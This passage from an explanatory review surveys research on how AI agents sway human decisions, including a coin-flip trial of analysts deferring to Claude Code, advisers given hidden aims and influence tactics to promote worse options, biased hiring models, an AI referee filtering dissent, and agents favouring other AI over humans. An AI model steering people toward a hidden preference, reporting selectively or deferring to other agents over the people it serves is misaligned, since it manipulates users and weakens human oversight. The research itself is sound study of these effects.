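The city keeps the old route if the group votes on the conclusion, but builds the extension if the group votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The member who chooses what the group votes on therefore decides the outcome, and no measure of voting power on either ballot captures this influence.

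Selective reporting can steer even an approver who is fully aware of it. Park links the problem to the theory of persuasion by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), whose courtroom example can be adapted to the transport department. Suppose 30% of proposed lines would succeed, and the analyst approves a line only if its chance of success is at least 50%. If she saw all the facts, she would approve 30% of proposals. A drafting agent that wants more approvals can label every good line "promising", along with three sevenths of the bad ones. The label then covers 60% of proposals, half of which are good. Even though she knows how the agent uses the label and correctly judges that a promising line has a 50% chance of success, she approves twice as many lines as she would with all the facts. One remedy in the literature Park reviews is to have advocates for opposing sides, so that the losing side has a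 reason to bring up what the winning side left out.

An agent that decides what gets into the shared workspace can have an even larger effect. Kuhle considers an AI referee that admits every contribution that agrees with it and only a fraction r of those that disagree. Suppose contributors are right 70% of the time and the AI is wrong on a particular question. The referee admits all of the 30% of contributions that share its error, but only a fraction r of the 70% that are correct. If r is below 0.43, most of the admitted contributions support the wrong answer, even though nobody copied anything. An analyst who reads everything in the workspace and weighs it fairly will then reach the wrong conclusion.

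Arguing with the agents may not widen the menu much either. Park represents a commercial model as having a limited budget for departing from its default recommendation. The vendor sets this budget in training, and users can't enlarge it. Moving a model to an even split takes a budget of 0.51 nats (a unit of information) if it favours an option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%. In Park's experiments with 20 two-option business decisions, a version of Meta's Llama model that had gone through this training was much less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure than the version that hadn't, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The analyst's influence over the agents therefore has a limit set by the vendor, not by her or the city.

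### The same analyst under different measures

The measures can give very different results, as two imaginary analysts show. Each handles 200 proposals a year, six of which are unsound, and the agents vote for all of them. Anna has a veto and rejects exactly those six, because an AI checker marks them in red and she follows its marks. Beth has a vote of weight 1 and no veto, and works with agents that have no such checker. She identifies the same six from her own knowledge of the city and explains in the workspace why they are unsound, but the agents don't use what she writes.

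| Measure | Anna, who copies the checker | Beth, whom the agents ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Voting power (Banzhaf index) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of decisions she settles on her own knowledge | 0% | 0% |
| Change in the outcome if someone reverses her verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Information about quality in her verdicts | 0.19 bits per decision | 0.19 bits per decision |
| Unsound proposals the group could avoid by using her information on top of the AI's | 0 a year | 6 a year |
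| Independent votes' worth of evidence she adds | 0 | 1 |

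## Experiments that randomise which option the AI favours

Suppose 100 analysts each work on the bus line with an agent that recommends the peak-hour service, and 80 of them choose it. The agents may have influenced them, but the passenger counts may also point to that option, or the agents may have picked up the preference from the analysts. An experimenter can rule out the last two explanations by flipping a coin for each analyst to decide which option her agent favours. The coin is unrelated to the passenger counts and the analyst's opinions, so if her decisions follow it, her own judgment did not settle them.

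People who ignore their agents will match the coin about half the time, however popular one of the options is. If 80% of them prefer the peak-hour service, those whose agent argues for it will match the agent 80% of the time and those whose agent argues against it 20% of the time, which averages 50%. The AI's pull is then

pull = P(person chooses A if the AI favours A) − P(person chooses A if the AI favours B)

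which is 0 if nobody responds to the agent and 1 if everybody follows it. This is the same comparison as the one for the analyst's remark about the school holiday, except that the experimenter changes the AI's input and observes the people.

Randomising which option the AI favours also helps identify rubber-stamping, because two groups of similar people receive opposite proposals and the experimenter can see whether both groups accept them.

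### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a trial of this kind with professional analysts. Its *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

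The data came from an invented farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it. It would be worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the pairs of options, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each:

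| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | By production | 90% |
| How to compare them | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

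A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent had instructions to treat that preference as its own. It had to raise the decision when the analysis reached it and make the strongest case the data allowed. It could not lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

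Overall, their decisions matched the agent's lean 86% of the time. A coin lands on each side equally often, so the pull is about twice the match rate minus 100%, or 72 percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same figure from their own analysis, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. Although the analysts had the right to make every decision, at least 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had. The share is higher if some analysts chose an option because the agent opposed it. If none did, the other 28% would have come out the same either way, and the coin agreed with the analyst by chance in half of those, which brings the match rate up to 86%.

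In 38 cases, roughly a fifth of the total, the analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. When the agent argued for the other side, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 points. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude Code implemented it, then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions. According to 凤凰网, the analyst answered, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

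More often, the agent gave its view before the analysts had stated one. This happened in 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of them probably hadn't yet formed a view to give up, so "deferral" may be a slightly misleading word for what they did.

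### How the early choices settled the recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured rolling the service out or discontinuing it, and this had less effect. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of the analysts recommended one, against 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time. The trial is compatible with no direct effect, and also with an effect about twice the estimate. The lean also raised the rate of recommendations that contradicted the analyst's own estimate, by 23 points, but this result was even less certain, with a p-value of 0.110.

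The analysts did not necessarily keep control of the part that mattered, because each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. The first estimate clears the threshold and the second does not, so an analyst who lets the agent choose the measure has largely let it choose the recommendation, because little is left to decide after the estimate is made.

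An analysis outside the registered plan fits this explanation. Using only the results of the four coin flips, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The prediction covers at most 50 people because some analysts recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial. The 82% therefore has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way, but even the low end of that range is above 61%.

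The theory of joint decisions predicts this power over premises, which limits what a final sign-off can achieve. The analysts thought about the recommendation and mostly derived it correctly from their own estimates. If a manager had reserved only the last decision for a human, it would have been the one the agent directly influenced least, and the agent would already have shaped the others.

### What the analysts said about their choices

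After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 35% called it mostly or entirely their own. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

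Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions were also about as confident as those who departed from it at least once. They averaged 71 and 73 respectively on a scale from 0 (a conclusion no better than a coin flip) to 100 (one on which they would stake their professional reputation). No participant guessed that somebody had assigned the agent's position.

凤凰网 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who called this classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent argued openly and the analysts could read everything it wrote. The 15% is also easy to overinterpret, because the questionnaire asked why the analysts had chosen one option over the other, and people who find an argument convincing will usually give the argument rather than say where they heard it. Some of the overlap in arguments would have occurred without the agent, since the number of good reasons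 to measure yield per hectare is limited, but the near-verbatim answers are harder to explain that way.

The sense of ownership can mislead the people who rely on it. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, were swayed by the listed price as much as the students were. The students admitted this, but the professionals mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment. An organisation that asks its experts how much they relied on an AI would probably get similar answers. Turner likewise concludes that a person's disclosure of her reliance on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

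Experience did not clearly help participants resist the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial either. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), lists research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI as traits that did not reliably reduce that influence. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect of any of these, and nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of experience in analysis. All of them were also new to farming, whereas an agricultural economist might have started with a firm opinion on yield per hectare.

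### An instructed agent and an ordinary one

The main objection to the trial is that the agent had instructions to argue for one option. An ordinary agent might mention both options, or pick one without discussing it. The 72 points therefore measure how far experts follow an agent that argues honestly for one side, not how far they follow Claude Code in ordinary use.

An ordinary agent does have preferences, though. When Herdağdelen and colleagues simulated the task with an unmodified agent, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. Nobody knows whether it would have argued for them as hard as the trial's agents did when a human disagreed. If it did, the effect would be worse in one respect than in the trial, because it would push all the analysts towards the same options, whereas the coin flips spread them across both. Suppose 100 teams working alone would split evenly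 on each of four decisions. If they all used the same agent and it influenced them as much as in the trial, 86 would choose its default on any one decision, and about 55 would choose it on all four. Without the agent, only about 6 would make those same four choices. A reader who saw 55 teams agree would take it as strong evidence, although much of the agreement would come from one model's defaults. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn about this false consensus, particularly in AI safety research, where the model under study might help to choose the methods.

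An agent's default choices don't necessarily serve an agenda. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) uses data from a project in which many research teams asked whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human researchers' prior beliefs explained much of the variation in their results. When the experimenters gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, there was no detectable change in either agent's average estimate, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents did alter some of their methods, but not in the same directions as people with that belief. So an agent given an opinion on the subject doesn't necessarily steer the answer towards it. In the Anthropic trial, steering the answer required instructions about the individual choices.

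*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence that ordinary advice also moves people. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, people on average moved away from their initial leanings after reading a language model's advice, even though the model flattered them and offered more considerations in favour of those leanings. Most experts in an accompanying survey had expected the opposite, because language models tend to flatter their users. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect. Schwardmann attributes the movement to the information in the advice, and it does not show that people adopted the AI's preference. The finding does suggest that a person with an AI adviser often ends up with a different preference from the one she would have reached alone, even when nobody has told the AI to steer her.

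The researchers who ran the Anthropic trial registered their analysis plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a real weakness for borderline results such as the 17-point one, where a small change in method could matter, but hardly for an effect of 72 points. The participants' deference was not an error, because both options were defensible. Following a competent colleague on a toss-up is a sensible way to save effort, for the reasons economists give for rational deferral. The trial measures who settled the judgment calls. It can't show whether the same analysts would have accepted a bad choice, because testing that would require planting an error.

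The use of a single task is a more serious limitation. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are easier to sway when a task matters less to them and when the AI's bias doesn't conflict with their own. Participants had little stake in an invented cooperative or a choice between two statistical methods, and little bias of their own to conflict with the AI's. Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, was not surprised by the result, because scientists have known for years that small choices of method can change a study's findings. Lasser also points out that an organisation could use the effect on purpose. A government that set the biases of its AI agents could shift thousands of small decisions in a predictable direction, while each official remained free to decide otherwise.

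A small comparison in the trial weakens the case for having experts work without AI. Eleven further analysts did the task without it. Reviewers who didn't know who had used AI found serious flaws of method or code in 6 of these 11 analyses, against 3 of the 50 done with Claude Code. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. If the nine flawed analyses had been distributed at random among the 61 analysts, the probability of six or more falling in the smaller group would be less than one in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may differ from the others in skill or patience. Taken at face value, the trial's results indicate that the agent improved the quality of the work while taking over most of the judgment calls.

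### When the favoured option is worse

Other experiments give the AI a preference that people ought to resist. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked 233 people to rate four options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each scenario was designed so that one option was best. One adviser was neutral, another had the hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics.

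The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly 5 to 8. Multiplying the odds by 5 turns a 20% chance into a 56% chance. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Most people still found these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% rated one misaligned adviser helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, one of the misaligned advisers was rated about as helpful as the neutral one.

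These shifts are smaller than the 72 points among the analysts, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The participants here were rating their own preferences, in situations most people know something about, and one option was better. All of that should have made them harder to influence, but the AI still influenced them, which suggests that the analysts' deference did not depend entirely on the options being equally good.

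Following an AI's hiring recommendations can be unfair to applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured one racial group. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity groups to indicate whether an applicant was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who worked without AI or with an unbiased model selected all groups at equal rates. Those who worked with a biased model favoured the same group as the model up to 90% of the time.

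The comparison with unaided people shows that the preference came from the AI, since participants displayed none on their own. The 90% is the highest rate across conditions, not an average, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the analysts' 86%. Wilson, Sim and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the recommendations, and found that even those who considered them poor or unimportant were vulnerable to the bias in some circumstances. Taking an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how fast a person sorts words and images, before the screening made people 13% more likely to select candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status. The test addresses people's own biases rather than the AI's, but it may have made them look harder at the résumés.

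The people in this experiment made biased choices when the model was biased, though they chose fairly when it was fair. Having them make the final selection would therefore give a company little protection against a biased model.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice she gets. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

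weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the analyst expects the extended bus line to carry 400 passengers a day. The agents forecast 600, and she revises her estimate to 550. Her estimate has moved 150 of the 200 passengers between her original figure and the agents' forecast, so the weight of advice is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 400, 0.5 if she had moved to 500, and 1 if she had adopted their forecast.

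Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how good the agents are. If her errors and theirs are independent and their forecast is three times as precise as hers, a statistician would give it a weight of 0.75. If they have only repeated a number from a brochure, the weight should be close to 0. A group average of 0.75 could also mean either that everyone moves three quarters of the way to the agents' forecast, or that three people out of four copy the agents and the fourth ignores them. Only in the first case are people combining two sources of information.

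The formula can also measure how far the agents follow a human's advice, which makes it useful for mixed groups. If the agents forecast 600 passengers, the analyst objects that 400 is more realistic, and the agents revise their forecast to 580, the weight of her advice is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1. A workspace that records the weights in both directions would show how far each side moves towards the other.

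Its main limitation is that it needs an initial answer. In most of the Anthropic trial's decisions the agent spoke first, so there was no earlier position from which to measure a change. Randomising which option the agent favours avoids this problem, because it compares people who heard one argument with people who heard the opposite.

### Agreement and influence

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) collect measures of this kind and apply them to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. They define AI influence as the system's capacity to change the user's mind through its output, including by making her more or less confident in a decision she keeps. They think it is not enough to count how often people agree with the AI or switch their decisions.

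People can agree with an AI much more often than it changes their decisions. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans before seeing the AI's readings, and the two agree on 75. She then changes her mind on 6 of the other 25, so they end up agreeing on 81. The AI changed only 6% of her decisions, or 24% of those on which they had disagreed, but an observer who saw only the 81% agreement rate might suspect her of rubber-stamping.

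The next step is to ask whether the changes were for the better. When the AI and the clinician disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, one of them must be right, which leaves four possibilities:

| Clinician's first reading | AI's reading | Final reading | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance |
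| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance |

Some measures compare these patterns with each other. One divides the odds of detrimental self-reliance by the odds of beneficial over-reliance. If the radiologist wrongly sticks to her own reading on 12 of the 100 scans and accepts a correct suggestion on 4, the ratio is (12/88) ÷ (4/96), or about 3.3. A ratio above 1 means she rejects good corrections more often than she accepts them. The corresponding ratio for over-reliance is above 1 if she gives up correct readings more often than she keeps them.

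In the real data, clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied a lot. Campagner and colleagues found that their influence index was highest for X-rays, at 0.27. Clinicians who read MRI scans strongly tended to keep their own first reading, which reduced the AI's potential benefit.

This is nearly the opposite of what happened to the analysts at the farming cooperative, but the two tasks differ in ways that probably matter. A clinician reading a scan has her own evidence in front of her and is trained to interpret it, and the diagnosis has a right answer. The analysts were working on questions with no right answer, and most had not committed to a position before the agent gave its answer. How much people defer to AI varies, and a group may be able to raise or lower it by changing when the AI gives its answer and what people have seen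 by then.

### Making the second option visible

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose several remedies. An agent could present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Teams could mark judgment calls as they come up and state their assumptions aloud. They could also decide in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them.

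The trial allows a rough estimate of how much asking analysts for their view first might help. In the 38 cases where the analyst had already taken a side, the agent's effect was about 54 percentage points, judging by the rates of 60% and 6%. Since the average over all decisions was 72 points, the effect in the remaining cases must have been about 76. Analysts who commit unprompted probably hold stronger views than those who would commit only when asked, so asking first could help less than this difference suggests. Early commitment helps, but an agent that then argues for the other side will still change most people's minds.

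Having the agent argue for both options addresses the cause of its influence more directly. KIberblick reports that the agent influenced analysts by making the case for only one option. It rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other, and the analysts often didn't ask. Turner thinks users can fix some of this with standing instructions in a file, directing the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. An agent that writes both arguments can still write one of them better. KIberblick recommends that teams also record which alternatives the agent suggested and which ones a person examined, because reviewing only for mistakes won't catch a one-sided choice between two sound methods.

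According to Herdağdelen and colleagues, organisations need ways to measure deferral, since a signature under a recommendation is now weaker evidence that someone judged independently. A transport department could use their method for minor decisions. With the staff's consent, it could flip a coin to decide which of two acceptable options the agent argues for, then count how often staff choose that option. If the agent's influence were as strong as in the trial, 100 decisions would be enough to measure it to within about 14 points.

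## Experiments on groups of several people and several AI agents

In the farming-cooperative trial, each analyst worked with one agent and no colleagues. A mixed group can include several of each. If the transport department assigns the bus line to three analysts and five agents, the agents may all back the same plan, which looks like five independent opinions even if one model produced them all. The analysts may also take their questions to the agents and stop discussing the plan with each other. Either could reduce the analysts' influence, even if no single agent is especially persuasive.

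### Agents that agree with one another

People may feel pressure to agree with a group of agents simply because there are several of them. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) tested this with 93 people, who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone read the same prepared arguments, which the agents took turns presenting when there were several. Participants still felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one. The design isolates the effect of the number of agents well, but each condition had only about 31 people, and those who talked with five agents were on average six or seven years younger than the rest.

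Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how much the agents agreed with each other. Their 127 participants each stated an opinion and then chatted with three agents over four rounds. For some participants, all three agents opposed that opinion throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. A third group also started with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

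On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. Confidence rose later among people who watched supporting agents change sides, but it ended up higher than among those who faced a lone dissenter. They may have taken each change of side as new evidence, although the underlying information was the same. The effects on questions of value were smaller and less consistent.

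People who faced three opponents probably also read more arguments against their view, so Lee and Lee can't separate the effect of social pressure from the effect of the arguments as cleanly as the headcount experiment did. Their clearest results also measure how much people's views changed, regardless of direction, and some participants moved away from the agents' position. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held their view more firmly. Some dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. A dissenting agent might therefore make an analyst think harder about the bus line, if she believes the agent is independent of the others.

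Agents can conform too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave 12 open-weight language models questions along with a wrong answer shared by seven peers, who were labelled as either AI assistants or humans. The models trusted the peers labelled as AI more. If agents in a shared workspace behave this way, they would give the analyst's remark about the school holiday less weight than the same remark from another agent.

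### Twenty-four players and one shape

In the most detailed experiment on the mix of people and agents, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 24 players formed a group and played a game. They all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the players at random, and each player described the figure in one English sentence. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a similarity score. The human players, recruited from Chinese universities, earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

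The figure has no correct description, so players do best by writing what they expect their next partner to write. Over many rounds, a group tends to settle on a shared way of describing it. Chen and colleagues ran the game with 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 agents among the 24 players.

To measure consensus, they converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. They then averaged the similarity of all pairs of players in the last round, after adjusting for each player's habitual style. This shows how strongly the group agreed, but not who gave way. For that, they calculated how far each player had moved towards the other side's starting point:

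movement = distance from the other side's average opening sentence in round 1 − distance from that same average in round 40

Suppose a woman opens with "a rabbit sitting down", which is 0.7 from the agents' average opening, and ends with "two triangles above a square", which is 0.2 from it. She has moved 0.5 towards the agents.

This measure probably exaggerates how much of the movement came from the humans. The agents' opening sentences were much more alike than the humans', so a person who adopts the agents' style ends up close to the agents' average. An agent that copies a person who saw a rabbit may still be far from the humans' average, because other people saw different things, such as dancers and boats.

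### Whose words and whose concepts survived

Chen and colleagues also traced where the final descriptions came from. For words, the method has five steps:

1. List the words that appear in every one of the last five rounds, leaving out common ones such as "the".
2. Find the round in which each word first appeared, and count how often agents and humans used it in the three rounds starting there.
3. Divide each side's count by its share of the group, so that neither side gets credit merely for being larger.
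4. Divide the agents' adjusted count by the sum of both adjusted counts, which gives the word a score from 0 (all human) to 1 (all agent).
5. Average the scores, giving more weight to words that players used more often at the end.

Suppose a group has 8 agents and 16 humans, and the agents and the humans each used "triangle" six times in total during the word's first three rounds. Dividing each total by that side's share of the group gives 6 ÷ ⅓ = 18 for the agents and 6 ÷ ⅔ = 9 for the humans, so the word's score is 18 ÷ (18 + 9), or 0.67.

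In the group with 8 agents, the average score was 0.607, which means that each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each human. Chen and colleagues report this as the agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, which is easy to misread because of the adjustment in step 3. Without that adjustment, the agents, who were a third of the players, accounted for roughly 44% of the early uses, and the humans together accounted for more than half.

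For concepts, the researchers broke each sentence down into objects, attributes and relations, and grouped similar sentences into clusters. "A rabbit sitting" and "a seated rabbit with long ears" would probably fall into one cluster. They then scored the clusters that survived to the end in the same way as the words, and compared the two scores:

conceptual-lexical ratio = (concept score + 0.01) ÷ (word score + 0.01)

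The 0.01 only prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the agents shaped the group's concepts more than its vocabulary, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

| Humans and agents | Final consensus | Who moved further | Conceptual-lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 0 | 0.695 | | |
| 21 and 3 | 0.751 | Agents, but possibly by chance | Below 1 |
| 16 and 8 | 0.534 | Humans | 0.60 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.594 | Humans | 1.24 |
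| 6 and 18 | 0.725 | Humans | 1.27 |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. A few agents strengthened the consensus, mostly by adapting to the humans. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other and the consensus weakened. With 18 agents, the consensus recovered, but it formed around the agents' way of describing the figure.

The ratio of 0.60 in the group with 8 agents implies a concept score of about 0.36, so those agents supplied more than their share of the words but less than their share of the concepts. With 18 agents, the concept score reached 100%, meaning that no human had used any surviving concept in its first three rounds. This score is fragile because six people write only 18 sentences in three rounds. If the agents had used a concept ten times in that period and one person had used it once, the concept's score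 would have been 77%.

The content of the descriptions also changed. With 3 agents, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 18 they listed triangles and squares. A language model rated how much each description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.80 with 3 agents to 0.05 with 18. The strength of agreement was very similar in the two groups, so measuring it alone would have missed this difference.

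The main weakness is the small number of groups. Judging by the participant counts, each condition had one group of 24, so the evidence for the three regimes comes from five groups. Players who have copied one another for 40 rounds are not independent observations, and one group may converge better than another because somebody thinks of a memorable phrase early. The very small p-values for the differences in consensus don't rule this out. The result for groups with 8 agents has somewhat better support, because two other groups with the same model and number of agents also reached only a weak consensus.

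### Stubborn, accommodating and weaker agents

Those two groups were part of a test of why the agents had so much influence. Chen and colleagues distinguish *adoption* (how far a player's sentence moves towards a partner's) from *persistence* (how similar it stays to the player's own previous sentence). In the first 20 rounds, humans adopted more than agents did, and the agents' behaviour changed less over the whole game.

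The researchers then changed the instructions for the 8 agents. Instructing them to imitate their partners left consensus about the same and lowered the conceptual-lexical ratio from 0.60 to 0.34. Instructing them to stick to their own wording lowered consensus by a further 9.6% and raised the ratio to 1.30. Chen and colleagues conclude that stubborn agents gain control over the concepts but reduce agreement. The ratio would also rise if the agents contributed fewer words, so it is weaker evidence of control than the concept score would be. Still, a few lines in a prompt evidently changed how the group's language developed, and in most organisations the human members of a group would never see those lines.

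In another group, the 8 agents ran on a smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Consensus rose to 0.725 and the ratio fell to 0.46. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's less consistent wording, which gave the humans nothing stable to move towards. More capable agents might therefore influence people more. But a comparison of two models from one family, both much less capable than the best systems of late 2026, can't establish that.

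Chen and colleagues built a network of who moved towards whom in each pairing and found no significant difference between the influence scores of individual agents and individual humans at any proportion of agents. The agents may have been influential collectively mainly because they started out alike and changed little, so each one pulled in the same direction.

### Agreement without approval

After the game, people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with 3 agents (p = 0.004). They were also somewhat more likely to say that AI had led the group to it, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.060).

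The questionnaire showed each person nine earlier exchanges and asked whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and how willing the person would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when people thought the partner was an AI, other things being equal. It was higher for descriptions close to the group's average. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead more willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, but only six people gave those ratings.

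An older experiment found a similar reluctance. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned that their partner was a bot. Labelling the agents may therefore protect people's influence to some degree, but it may also reduce cooperation that might have been useful.

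The six people behaved sensibly given the rules of the game. Each was paired with an agent in about 78% of rounds, and the game paid for matching, so anyone who kept writing about rabbits lost money. They may have adopted the agents' language without thinking it better. They still lost influence, but this is little evidence that agents can talk people out of a considered judgment. An analyst may give way for similar reasons if her department wants an agreed draft by Friday, even though she isn't paid for matching an agent's sentences.

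### Facilitators that have no vote

An agent can shift a decision without voting or favouring an option. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped allocate $7,200 in real donations. In each of three rounds, the members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then divided it again. The first study compared facilitators that ran on three different language models. The second, with 675 people, compared no facilitator with two kinds of AI facilitator. One summarised the discussion, and the other looked for problems such as premature agreement and asked questions.

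Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. The study could also have been too small to detect a small effect, because dropouts reduced it to 225 groups, short of the roughly 264 required by the power calculation. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the imbalance in how often members spoke barely changed.

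The people also sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. In the first study, the wordiest facilitators wrote most of the text in the chat. One that ran on Google's Gemini wrote 82% of the words, and the three people together wrote 18%.

The facilitators affected where the money went. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the p-values are below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after correcting for tests of nine charities under two facilitators. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated members' unusual proposals, making them more prominent and more respectable. The rules may have magnified the effect, because groups that agreed more had more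 say in the final payout, and a number someone had already proposed was convenient to agree on.

This is far less than the 72 points the agent moved the analysts in the farming trial. But that agent was told to argue for one side, while these facilitators were told only to help the discussion along. In the bus-line group, an agent that takes the minutes could shift the outcome in the same way, by choosing which of the analysts' suggestions to repeat.

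Facilitation can also increase what people contribute. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates in a "hidden profile" task, where each member has some information that the others lack and the group must pool it to find the best candidate. Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 56.5% with an AI facilitator. The model didn't have the answer, so it must have helped the members use their own knowledge. Unlike the charity groups, these groups had plenty of room to improve.

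### At the table or in a private room

The layout of a meeting can affect how openly people resist an agent. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues hold video discussions with a talking agent called Lisa. In one layout, Lisa appeared at a virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it appeared at the edge of the screen and could raise a hand, but could speak only when invited. In the third, each person could consult it in a private room. In every discussion, Lisa nudged the pair towards a hidden preference, such as prioritising cultural spaces in a school on Mars.

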